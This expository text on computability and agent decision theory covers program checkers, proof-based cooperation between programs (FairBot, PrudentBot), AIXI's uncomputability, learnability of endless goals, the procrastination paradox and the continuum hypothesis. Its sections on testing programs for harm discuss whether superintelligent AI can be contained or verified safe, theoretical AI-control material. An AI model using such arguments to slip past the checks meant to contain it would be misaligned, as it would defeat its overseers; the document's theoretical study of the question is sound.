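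Programmers call a test sound if everything it approves has the property, and complete if it approves everything that has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) notes that for behavioural properties of arbitrary programs, no analysis can be sound, complete and certain to finish. One of its examples is an agent that must stay within a refund limit. A sound checker might approve only programs that test whether the amount is at most $50 directly before every refund command. It would reject a program that calculates each refund as the remainder after dividing by 40, even though that program never pays more than $39. The programmer could add the unnecessary test and resubmit the program.

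Another method, proposed in George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), is for whoever supplies a program to attach a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient only has to run a proof checker, which always finishes, while the search for a proof might not. The program's author is usually better placed to find a proof, because she knows why the program works. But some harmless programs have no such proof. For example, suppose a program runs the 215-state machine from the previous section and does something forbidden only if that machine halts. If ZF is consistent, the program is harmless, but ZF cannot prove this.

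A designer can also build only programs that are easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes assembling AI systems from a finite set of operations with proven properties, and requiring that the systems always halt. If a programming language fixes the number of repetitions of every loop in advance, every program in it halts, so our agent can learn the reply of a partner written in that language by running the partner. Other questions about such programs remain hard. For example, a program could output "defect" when it receives an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and "cooperate" otherwise. This program always halts, but proving that it never defects would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven.

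If the designer limits the memory as well, even such questions become decidable, because the program has only finitely many possible states. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find that deciding safety is PSPACE-complete for AI agents with bounded memory and running time, which means it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

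### Programs that read each other

The question becomes harder when the other program also tries to predict the agent. Suppose two programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If neither program has information about the other, defecting earns $1 more whatever the other does. Now suppose each program receives the other's code before choosing.

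In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). No program can exploit it, but it defects even if the other program's text differs only by an extra space.

One improvement is to run the other program and copy its move. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

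Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false about programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less obvious what two FairBots do with each other, since each one's choice seems to require the other's to be settled first.

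### Why two FairBots cooperate

They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which earlier led a proof-searching agent to take $5 instead of $10. For Peano arithmetic, the theorem means that if the system proves "if φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then φ", it also proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and add the negation of φ as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that φ is not provable in Peano arithmetic, because otherwise φ would be true. If Peano arithmetic does not prove φ, adding the negation of φ cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged system can also prove this, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent. So the negation of φ contradicts Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic proves φ.

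Now let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. Anyone can see from the programs' texts that if B is provable, the first FairBot cooperates, and that if A is provable, the second does. Peano arithmetic can prove this.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and so is B.
3. So Peano arithmetic proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
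4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, though it might seem just as consistent. This is because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, just as Lean cannot prove that a statement is independent of Lean's axioms.

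Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the agent in the five-and-ten problem does worse with more time, because with enough time it always takes the $5. For that agent, as for FairBot, finding a proof of the sentence makes the sentence true. FairBot does well only because its sentence describes a good outcome.

The argument applies even if the two programs look different, for example because they are written in different programming languages. One can search for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, while the other adds the axiom that it is consistent. The argument relies only on both programs being able to use every proof in Peano arithmetic.

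FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns $2 when it could have earned $3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot passes this test and CooperateBot fails it. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that Peano arithmetic does not prove the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". PrudentBot therefore looks for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

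| Other program | CliqueBot earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $3 | $2 | $3 |
| DefectBot | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Identical copy | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| The same program in another language | $1 | $2 | $2 |

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the argument to show that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium, in which neither programmer gains by submitting a different program. A program that defects against FairBot gets $1 and one that cooperates gets at most $2.

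### When the search has a limit

FairBot as described cannot work as a real program, because if there is no proof, it searches forever and never defects. Barasz and colleagues prove their results about arithmetical formulas instead, and note that versions with limited searches behave the same way if the limit is high enough.

Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) works this out for proof systems with limited resources. Its FairBot searches only proofs of length up to k and defects if it finds none, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. This is possible because an argument about a long search can be much shorter than the search. For example, a few lines of program and the seven digits of 1,000,000 are enough to describe a search through all proofs of up to a million symbols.

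Critch's published proof had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years. According to *Math for AI safety*, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. A version of the theorem for a specially designed proof system now has a proof in Lean. It was still an open problem in September how large k has to be in any standard system.

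In *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote nine such programs in Lean, with machine-checked proofs of how they play each other. An automated system then re-proved 40 of the 45 results without help.

The limited FairBot is a sound test that defects when the answer is unknown. It can therefore defect against a program that would have cooperated, such as one that makes a long calculation first. With no limit, it could follow any other cooperating program's run to the end, and so would eventually find a proof that the program cooperates.

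Critch has also suggested a way to reach cooperation without Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains this approach and prefers it. Let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it can prove "if x is provable, then x". If x is provable, that conditional is provable too, because it follows from x. Both programs then cooperate, so x is true. This reasoning is itself a proof of "if x is provable, then x", so both programs find the proof they are looking for and cooperate. The lemma behind this argument is named after James Payor.

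### Running the other program

A small change also fixes the strategy of running the other program and copying its move. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately, and otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two copies meet, the chain of runs will eventually end with a program that cooperates immediately. The others copy that move, so both players cooperate.

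At ε = 5%, a chain contains 20 runs on average, and about one in 170 chains is longer than 100. Because the program is simple, it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time and so earns 95 cents on average instead of $1.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that long running times are the main weakness. The problem is much worse with three players. If each program has to run both of the others, every run starts two more unless it stops at once, so the number of runs nearly doubles at each stage. At ε = 5%, the calculation has about a 95% chance of never ending.

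### Credences about a partner

If the search for a proof ends without finding one, an agent with a logical inductor can still assign a probability p to the sentence "this program cooperates with me". With the stakes used above, the expected value of a deal is 2p − (1 − p) dollars, so the agent should accept if p is above one third.

Of the 55 programs that the sound test did not approve, 15 cooperate, so a random one cooperates with probability 0.27, and an agent that can't tell them apart should refuse them all. An inductor may do better by learning from how similar programs have behaved. Suppose it gives 20 of the 55 a credence of 0.6, and 12 of those do cooperate. Dealing with these 20 earns $24 and loses $8, which raises the total from $90 to $106. The agent then deals with some programs that don't cooperate, so it has to care more about the money than about the literal goal.

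In the prisoner's dilemma itself, a credence helps less. If the other program's move does not depend on the agent's, defecting earns $1 more at any credence. Let p be the agent's credence that the other program cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q its credence that the other program cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 1 + 2q, so the agent should cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than one half. One of these credences is about a move the agent will not make, and Garrabrant's five-and-ten example showed that an inductor's conditional prices for such moves can be badly wrong. FairBot avoids this problem because it needs only a proof of what the other program will do and does not have to estimate the results of its own moves.

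### Testing programs for harm

The best-known use of these ideas in writing about AI is an argument that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program would harm humans. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) makes the argument by supposing that such a program, Harm, exists. For any machine T and input I, one can write a program that first runs T on I, which is harmless in itself, and then carries out a harmful command. This program does harm exactly if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

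The proof is correct. It is Rice's argument with harm in place of cooperation, and it shows that no test for harm is right about all programs. Yampolskiy (2020) also notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs", so people may still be able to judge the particular system they have built.

The article's title claims more than this because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. An operator who stops every program she cannot prove harmless prevents the harm, but she does not meet this definition because she also stops harmless programs. The theorem rules out only containment without false alarms.

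They anticipate the reply that a designer could restrict the class of programs. They answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The theorem does not support this judgement about engineering, because a program can be easy to verify even if its language can express programs that are not. Since 2009, the operating-system kernel seL4, written in the ordinary language C, has had a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. However, it has only about 10,000 lines of code, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

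Alfonseca and colleagues also compared the problem to Busy Beaver machines. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines had not been shown either to halt or to run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder, which is probably true. However, contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge have since settled every five-state machine, even though the general halting problem is undecidable.

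### Restricting the agent or its tools

Franco and Gershenson apply the argument to current AI agents, which consist of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs. The model alone causes no difficulty, because it does a fixed amount of computing for each piece of text. They consider a simple agent that runs a harmless program p on its input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program. The agent is safe on a given input only if p never finishes, so no test is right for every input. An operator who stopped each program after an hour would remove this particular difficulty, since running p for an hour would show what the agent does next.

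They also warn that systems that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might send salary records only to a second agent inside the company, which publishes whatever it receives. Under the proposal of Melo and colleagues, a designer who builds a system from proven parts must therefore also prove that combining them preserves the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* adds an argument, based on Gödel's work, that some systems are safe even though the framework used to check them cannot prove it. This is true, but a designer can instead choose a system whose safety she can prove, if she can find one that is also useful.

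Pérez-Acle makes this reply precise. He separates the programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those it must refuse, and leaves the rest to its discretion. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains all of the first group and none of the second. If the only programs it must admit are those that arrive with a valid proof of safety, the proof checker provides such a list. None of the theorems addresses how much useful work those programs can do, which is an empirical question.

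All these arguments simplify the problem by assuming that harm is already defined. Alfonseca and colleagues include an explicit command that harms humans, and Pérez-Acle has a single forbidden operation. Franco and Gershenson decline to define danger, since a program that benefits one person can injure another. A real program has no explicit command for harming humans. It might do harm by sending a persuasive message, or by giving correct advice to the wrong person. A designer who uses only checkable programs still has to specify what they must not do, and a proof checker cannot determine whether that specification is right.

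## Goals with no finishing point

When a designer requires that a program never do some forbidden thing, there is no last day on which anyone can declare that the program kept the rule. Other goals are endless in different ways. Suppose an agent looks after a lighthouse and will run for ever. It might have any of these goals:

- ring the fog bell at some time
- never let the lamp go out
- keep the lamp lit every night from some night on
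- clean the lens infinitely often

The agent can achieve the first goal on any night, and a silent night never makes it fail, because it can still ring the bell tomorrow. A single dark night makes it fail the second goal, which no finite number of lit nights is enough to achieve. Nothing that happens by any particular night settles the other two. If the lamp goes out, the unbroken run of lit nights may still begin tomorrow, and after a thousand lit nights the lamp may go out again. A thousand cleanings don't achieve the goal of cleaning the lens infinitely often, and an agent that has neglected the lens for a thousand nights can still achieve it.

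### Counting "there is" and "for all"

Written out in full, the goals differ in how they use "there is" and "for all":

- There is a night n on which the bell rings.
- For all nights n, the lamp is lit on n.
- There is a night m such that, for all later nights n, the lamp is lit on n.
- For all nights m, there is a later night n on which the agent cleans the lens.

Logicians classify statements about whole numbers by the same patterns in the arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene introduced in 1943. The part that follows "there is" and "for all" must be a condition a program can check, such as "program P halts on input x within t steps". A statement that uses only "there is" is Σ1, and one that uses only "for all" is Π1. Each switch between the two phrases raises the number by one, so "there is … for all" is Σ2 and "for all … there is" is Π2. Two uses of "there is" in a row count as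 one, since a program can search for a pair of numbers just as it can search for one.

"P halts on x" is therefore Σ1, and Goldbach's conjecture is Π1. "P halts on every input" is Π2, because it means that for every input x there is a number t such that P halts on x within t steps. "P halts on only finitely many inputs" is Σ2.

Like undecidability, the levels separate families of sentences, not single sentences. A program can run every program on every input in parallel and list the pairs that halt. If another program could list the pairs that run forever, we could solve the halting problem by waiting to see which list a given pair appeared on. So the halting problem is Σ1 but not Π1. Likewise, each level n has families that are Σn but not Πn, and these belong to no lower level. Emil Post showed in the 1940s that a program able to look up the answer to any halting question could list the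 true members of any Σ2 family, one able to look up Σ2 answers could do the same for Σ3, and so on.

The form of a single sentence still affects what we can learn from a proof that it is independent. Any Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is true if Peano arithmetic cannot refute it, but a Π2 sentence can be false even then. For example, let P be a program that ignores its input and searches for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, P never halts, so "P halts on every input" is false. But Peano arithmetic cannot refute that sentence, since doing so would amount to proving ZF consistent.

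### Endless histories

No agent can change whether a sentence about numbers is true, but the lighthouse goals are about an infinite sequence of nights that the agent helps to produce, so they need their own classification. We can treat each goal as the set of histories that fulfil it. A set is open if every history in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership, as ringing the bell does. It is closed if every history outside it has a finite beginning that guarantees exclusion, as a dark night does for "never let the lamp go out". A history fulfils the lamp goal with "from some night on" if it is in at least one of infinitely many closed sets, one for each possible starting night. It fulfils the lens goal if it is in every one of infinitely many open sets.

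These classes are analogous to Σ1, Π1, Σ2 and Π2, but their definitions don't involve programs. Suppose the agent must ring the bell on night n exactly when the nth program on some list halts. Any mistake happens on a specific night, so the goal is a closed set. But if the agent rings for a program that never halts, there may be no way to discover the mistake.

The table adds a version of the bell goal with a deadline, which is both open and closed.

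| Goal | Can success be certain by some night? | Can failure be certain by some night? | A reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell by night 30 | yes | yes | pay when the bell rings, and nothing after night 30 |
| Ring the bell at some time | yes | no | pay when the bell first rings |
| Never let the lamp go out | no | yes | pay at the start, and take the money back on the first dark night |
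| Keep the lamp lit from some night on | no | no | fine the agent $1 for each dark night; the total stays finite exactly if it succeeds |
| Clean the lens infinitely often | no | no | pay $1 for each cleaning; the total grows without limit exactly if it succeeds |

No single payment fits the last two goals, and paying by running total rewards more than the goals require. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible will clean the lens every night, even though cleaning it once a century would satisfy the goal.

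The sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but a daily bet on it always won. It has the same form as the version of the lamp goal that says "from some night on", so no number of daily checks could have shown that it was false.

### Right in the end, without knowing it

A program can still eventually settle on the right answer to a question it may never finish checking. To guess whether P halts on x, it can run P on x while answering "never halts", and switch to "halts" if P stops. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. If P runs forever, the program is right from the start but can never confirm that its answer is final. If it could always do so, it would solve the halting problem.

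Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold published the general idea in adjacent papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1965. A family of questions is limit-computable if some program, given any question in the family, changes its answer only finitely many times and ends on the right one. Putnam also considered programs with a fixed limit on the number of changes. "P halts and Q does not" needs at most two, since the program starts with "no", changes to "yes" if P halts before Q, and changes back if Q halts later. Other families have no such limit. For example, a search for the nth Busy Beaver number changes its answer with each new record, and no fixed number of changes is enough for every n.

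Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a provisional answer. The answer is right if the program has run long enough, but we do not know how long that is.

Joseph Shoenfield had already found in 1959 which families these are. His limit lemma shows that a family is limit-computable exactly when the conditions for "yes" and for "no" can both be written in the form "there is … for all". If a program's answers settle down, then "yes" is right exactly when there is a time such that, for all later times, the program answers "yes", and the same holds for "no". In the other direction, a program can list every candidate for the "there is" part of either condition and always give the answer that belongs to the first candidate it has not yet refuted. It eventually finds a counterexample to each false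 candidate, so it settles on the first true one.

"Halts on every input" is beyond the reach of any such program. Suppose a guesser G always settled on the right answer. Write a program P that, on input n, works out G's guesses about P itself at times n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and halts as soon as one of them is "no". (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.)

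- If G settles on "yes", then from some time on it never guesses "no". P runs for ever on every input from that time on, so "yes" is wrong.
- If G settles on "no", then whatever n is, P finds a "no" at time n or later. P halts on every input, so "no" is wrong.

The agent can get a weaker kind of evidence by running P on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and recording a success each time P halts. If P halts on every input, the successes never stop. Otherwise, they stop at some point.

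Being right in the limit also differs from becoming certain. If ZF is consistent, the simple guesser is always right about the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction, but a logical inductor working from ZF never becomes certain that this machine runs for ever.

### What finite practice can teach

So far the agent has known how its surroundings work. In reinforcement learning, it has to learn this by trying actions and seeing what happens. Researchers often state its goal in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying the behaviour of programs. The logic has operators for "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", and the last two are enough to express all four lighthouse goals. For example, the third is "eventually always lit".

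Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these goals an agent can provably learn to pursue. By their standard, the agent must, with high probability, find a policy nearly as good as the best after a number of practice steps that may depend on the size of its environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They proved that an agent can meet this standard only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it has met the goal. "Keep the lamp lit for 100 nights" satisfies this condition, but none of the four endless goals does.

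The argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Suppose an agent is in a room with two levers and must pull one at every step. One lever opens a door to a garden with probability p per pull, and the other drops the agent into a cellar with probability p. The agent wants to reach the garden eventually, and pulling the right lever for long enough is certain to work. It can practise and start again as often as it likes, but until one of the levers does something, it can only guess which is which.

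The agent needs at least 1,609 practice pulls to have a 90% chance of choosing correctly if p is 1 in 1,000, and about 1.6 million if p is 1 in a million. Because it does not know p, no number of pulls can guarantee that 90% chance. The same example works for the goal "never fall into the cellar". When Yang and colleagues tested published learning algorithms, the practice needed rose steeply as they lowered p from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000.

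A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent must reach the garden within 100 pulls. If p is one in a million, even the right lever gives it only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting there, so choosing the wrong lever barely lowers its chance of success. If p is large enough to matter, the agent will probably learn from practice which lever is right.

The theorem requires success in every possible environment, but Yang and colleagues describe earlier work that requires less. If the agent knows that p is at least one in a thousand, 1,609 pulls are enough in this example. In another method, the agent practises for a fixed time and then reports how far its policy might be from the best, although the reported gap may be the largest possible. An agent that never stops practising will, with probability 1, eventually see a lever work. It therefore learns the right choice in the limit, but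 nobody can say in advance when.

### Goals that fade with time

Some goals about an endless history are learnable because the distant future hardly affects them. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) considers goals that give each history a score. A score is continuous if we can make the scores of two histories as close as we like by requiring the histories to agree for long enough from the start. "Ring the bell at some time" is not continuous. A history in which the bell first rings on night 1,000,000 scores 1, and one that matches it until then but stays silent forever scores 0.

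Discounting makes a score continuous. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value with each night of delay. Everything after the first 459 nights is then worth less than 1% of the greatest possible total, so an agent that ignores it loses very little. Yang and colleagues prove that any continuous score is learnable from a finite amount of practice, and that if a program can also compute the score to any accuracy, the learning procedure is computable. They prove this by cutting off each history at a suitable length and applying a known algorithm for fixed-length tasks. They also found a learnable goal that does not meet the condition, so the condition is not necessary.

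The goals they prove learnable include a discounted substitute for temporal-logic goals, from Bozkurt and colleagues. Roughly, if the goal is "clean the lens infinitely often", each cleaning gives a reward of 0.01 and reduces the value of all later rewards by 1%, while a night without cleaning reduces it by only 0.01%. An agent that cleans every night for ever gets a total reward of 1. An agent that cleans every tenth night for ever also fulfils the original goal, but gets about 0.92. An agent that cleans for 1,000 nights and then stops gets 0.99996, although it fails the original goal. If both reductions are made small enough, the every-tenth-night agent gets more than the one that stops after 1,000 nights. But for any fixed setting, another agent that stops later still gets more, so the substitute matches the original goal only in a limit that no actual setting reaches.

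### How uncomputable the ideal agent is

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of an ideal learning agent. It receives an observation and a reward after each action, treats every computable environment as possible, and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe. It then takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that averaging the reward an agent would earn across all these environments, using the same weights, gives a formal measure of its intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but no program can compute either AIXI or the measure.

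Leike and Hutter prove the first part by supposing that a program computes AIXI's choices. Then another program could run an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI gives this environment some weight w above zero. After following its own policy there for long enough, AIXI expects a reward of less than w from continuing. Doing something else has an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI should do that, which contradicts the assumption that the program had computed its best choice.

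They then ask how far up the hierarchy AIXI is. They argue that an ideal has to be at least limit-computable if it is to guide practical research, and their results depend on how exact the agent must be:

| Agent | Always takes the best action | Takes actions within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting rewards received before the world ends | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
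| AIXI as first defined, with an infinite future | at most two levels above | at most one level above |

The first difficulty is ties. A program can approximate the values of two actions ever more closely, but even if they agree to a million decimal places, it cannot determine whether they are exactly equal. An agent does not need to determine this if it accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

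The other difficulty comes from environments that may end. The original definition of AIXI counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while the other gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the 0.01. Counting all rewards received fixes this and also moves the agent down a level in the arithmetical hierarchy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero over time.

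Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend these results to other goals by replacing AIXI's rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. They prove that a best policy always exists for such functions. They leave out goals like "clean the lens infinitely often", which no finite stretch of nights affects, because such goals often have no best policy. They also question whether an environment that stops making predictions should count as the world ending. It can instead be read as the agent not knowing what comes next, and this reading can make the agent's values easier to compute.

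AIXI considers only environments that programs can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI agent may not be one of these, in which case AIXI's predictions may never become accurate.

### The button that nobody presses

An agent with an endless goal can also fail because it trusts itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox in 2013. An agent wants someone to press a button at some time, and it does not matter when. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that someone will press it on a later day. It reasons as follows:

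1. Tomorrow the agent will press the button unless it has proved that someone will press it later still.
2. Whatever it proves tomorrow will be true.
3. So, whether or not it presses the button tomorrow, someone will press it after today.

The agent therefore leaves the button alone and, reasoning the same way every day, never presses it. Each day's conclusion relies on the next day's, and none relies on anyone actually pressing the button.

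The argument depends on the second step. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system can prove that all its own theorems are true, so an agent that uses the same system every day cannot take this step. But an agent that improves needs something like this step. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, note that if an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The agent has to trust its successor on general grounds, and it has to trust its own later self in the same way once that self has learned more.

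One way around Löb's theorem is to use a different system each day, where each system proves that everything the next one proves is true. An infinite sequence of such systems can be consistent, but every system in it proves something false about whole numbers. In this case, each system falsely proves that someone presses the button. The agent never discovers the mistake, because after any finite number of days without a press, someone could still press the button later. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a good account of trust has to avoid both Löb's theorem and the paradox.

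Using probabilities instead of proofs does not solve the problem by itself. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that can ask an idealised oracle how likely other such agents are to take an action. Each agent presses the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1. If that probability were below 1 on some day, it would also be below 1 the next day, so the next day's agent would press the button, which would make the probability 1. The only consistent answer is therefore 1 on every day. Pressing and waiting then look equally good to every agent, so it is consistent for none of them to press.

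### Ways out, and what they change

Discounting gives the agent a reason to act now. If a press loses 1% of its value with each day's delay, pressing today is worth 1 and pressing tomorrow is worth 0.99. But discounting also changes the goal from pressing at some time to pressing soon. The discounting agent prefers an 80% chance of a press today, worth 0.80, to a certain press in 30 days, worth 0.74, whereas an agent with the original goal would choose the certain press.

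With a deadline of day 30, the agent may still delay pressing the button for 29 days, but on the last day it can no longer rely on pressing it later. The goal has either succeeded or failed by the end of day 30. A press on day 31 would have fulfilled the original goal but does not fulfill this one.

Doubt about the future can get the agent to press the button without changing its goal. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each night that something will stop the agent from ever pressing the button, waiting a day is worth at most 0.999, compared with 1 for pressing today, so the agent presses today. But if it values the effort it saves by waiting at 0.002 a day, it may put off pressing again. A rule to press whenever the two options look equally good has the same weakness.

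The agent could also keep the same goal but set its own deadline by limiting how often it may pass the job on. It picks a whole number, however large, and each day's agent trusts the next only if the number has gone down. Whole numbers cannot go down for ever, so eventually an agent has no successor it trusts and has to press the button itself.

Finally, the agent could compare whole plans instead of deciding day by day. "Press on day 1" fulfils the goal and "always leave it until tomorrow" does not, so the choice is easy. This method fails if waiting improves the button. Suppose the agent can press it only once, and on day n it works with probability n/(n + 1), which is one half on day 1 and 99% on day 99. Pressing on any day is worse than pressing a day later, and never pressing is worst, so there is no best plan. John Pollock made the same point in 1983 with a wine that improves for ever.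 Discounting also restores a best plan here. At 1% a day, days 9 and 10 are equally good and better than all the others.

The lens goal allows the same procrastination, because skipping any one night makes no difference to whether the agent cleans infinitely often. No single deadline can fix this, but the designer can require a cleaning at least once every thirty nights, so that anyone can see a failure when it happens. The new goal is stricter, since it rules out histories in which the cleanings become rarer and rarer but never stop.

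## The continuum hypothesis and other statements the axioms leave open

Suppose the benefactor with the three envelopes replaces Goldbach's conjecture with the continuum hypothesis, but still offers $100 for a right answer and $90 for playing safe. Suppose also that a second agent gets a reward of 1 if the hypothesis is true. The usual axioms do not settle the hypothesis, no calculation can reveal the answer, and some logicians doubt that there is one.

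### An infinity in between

Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that there are more real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, than whole numbers. His later, simpler proof starts by assuming that we have a list of all the real numbers. We can then construct a decimal whose nth digit is 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. This decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

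Cantor then looked for an infinite set of real numbers larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no such set exists. Mathematicians write ℵ0 for the size of the set of whole numbers and ℵ1 for the next size up, so in ZFC the hypothesis means that there are exactly ℵ1 real numbers. David Hilbert put the question first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

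### Two models that disagree

A model of set theory is a collection of objects, with a relation that serves as membership, in which all the axioms are true. Every theorem is true in every model because each step of a proof preserves truth. So if a statement is true in one model and false in another, the axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

Kurt Gödel found a model in which the continuum hypothesis is true, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* recounts. He started from any model and kept only the sets that can be built in stages, each adding only the sets that a formula can define from earlier ones. The result, called L or the constructible universe, still satisfies the axioms. Gödel proved that every real number in L appears within the first ℵ1 stages. Each of those stages adds only countably many sets (no more than there are whole numbers), so L has only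 ℵ1 real numbers.

In 1963 Paul Cohen used a method called forcing to add sets instead. He started with a model that is countable when seen from outside and built a new infinite sequence of 0s and 1s a few digits at a time. The new sequence has to differ somewhere from every sequence already in the model. Because the model is countable, we can list these requirements and meet them in turn, so the finished sequence is not in the model. Cohen added ℵ2 such sequences at once (ℵ2 is the next size after ℵ1) and showed that the enlarged model still satisfies ZFC and that the original ℵ1 and ℵ2 are still different sizes in it. The enlarged model therefore has at least ℵ2 real numbers, so the continuum hypothesis is false in it.

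A countable model of set theory contains only countably many real numbers, but they are uncountable inside the model because every list of them all lies outside it.

Gödel's and Cohen's results together show that, if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. William Easton's work implies that ZFC would then also be consistent with there being exactly ℵ17 real numbers.

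### What no program can detect

If ZFC is consistent, it also leaves its own consistency statement unsettled. Most logicians think that statement is definitely true or definitely false. If it were false, a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC would eventually halt. No program could test the continuum hypothesis this way, which concerns all infinite sets of real numbers at once.

| | "ZFC is consistent" | The continuum hypothesis |
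|---|---|---|
| Could a halting program refute it? | yes | no |
| If ZFC cannot refute it, is it true? | yes | this does not follow |
| Does adding it to ZFC prove that more programs run for ever? | yes | no |
| Do large cardinal axioms settle it? | yes, many of them prove it | no |

The third row follows from comparing models. Every model of ZF has a constructible part with the same whole numbers, so the same arithmetical sentences are true in both. ZFC and the continuum hypothesis are both true in the constructible part, so every arithmetical theorem of ZFC plus the hypothesis is true there, and hence in the original model. By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, a sentence that is true in every model of ZF is a theorem of ZF, so these arithmetical theorems can be proved without the hypothesis.

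The same argument works for the negation of the hypothesis, because Cohen's method also leaves the whole numbers unchanged. Joseph Shoenfield's 1961 absoluteness theorem also covers many statements about real numbers. A sentence is absolute between two models if it is true in both or false in both.

An agent that cares only about what programs do can therefore ignore the continuum hypothesis. Assuming the hypothesis would not save much work, since anyone can turn a proof that uses it into a proof about L that is only moderately longer.

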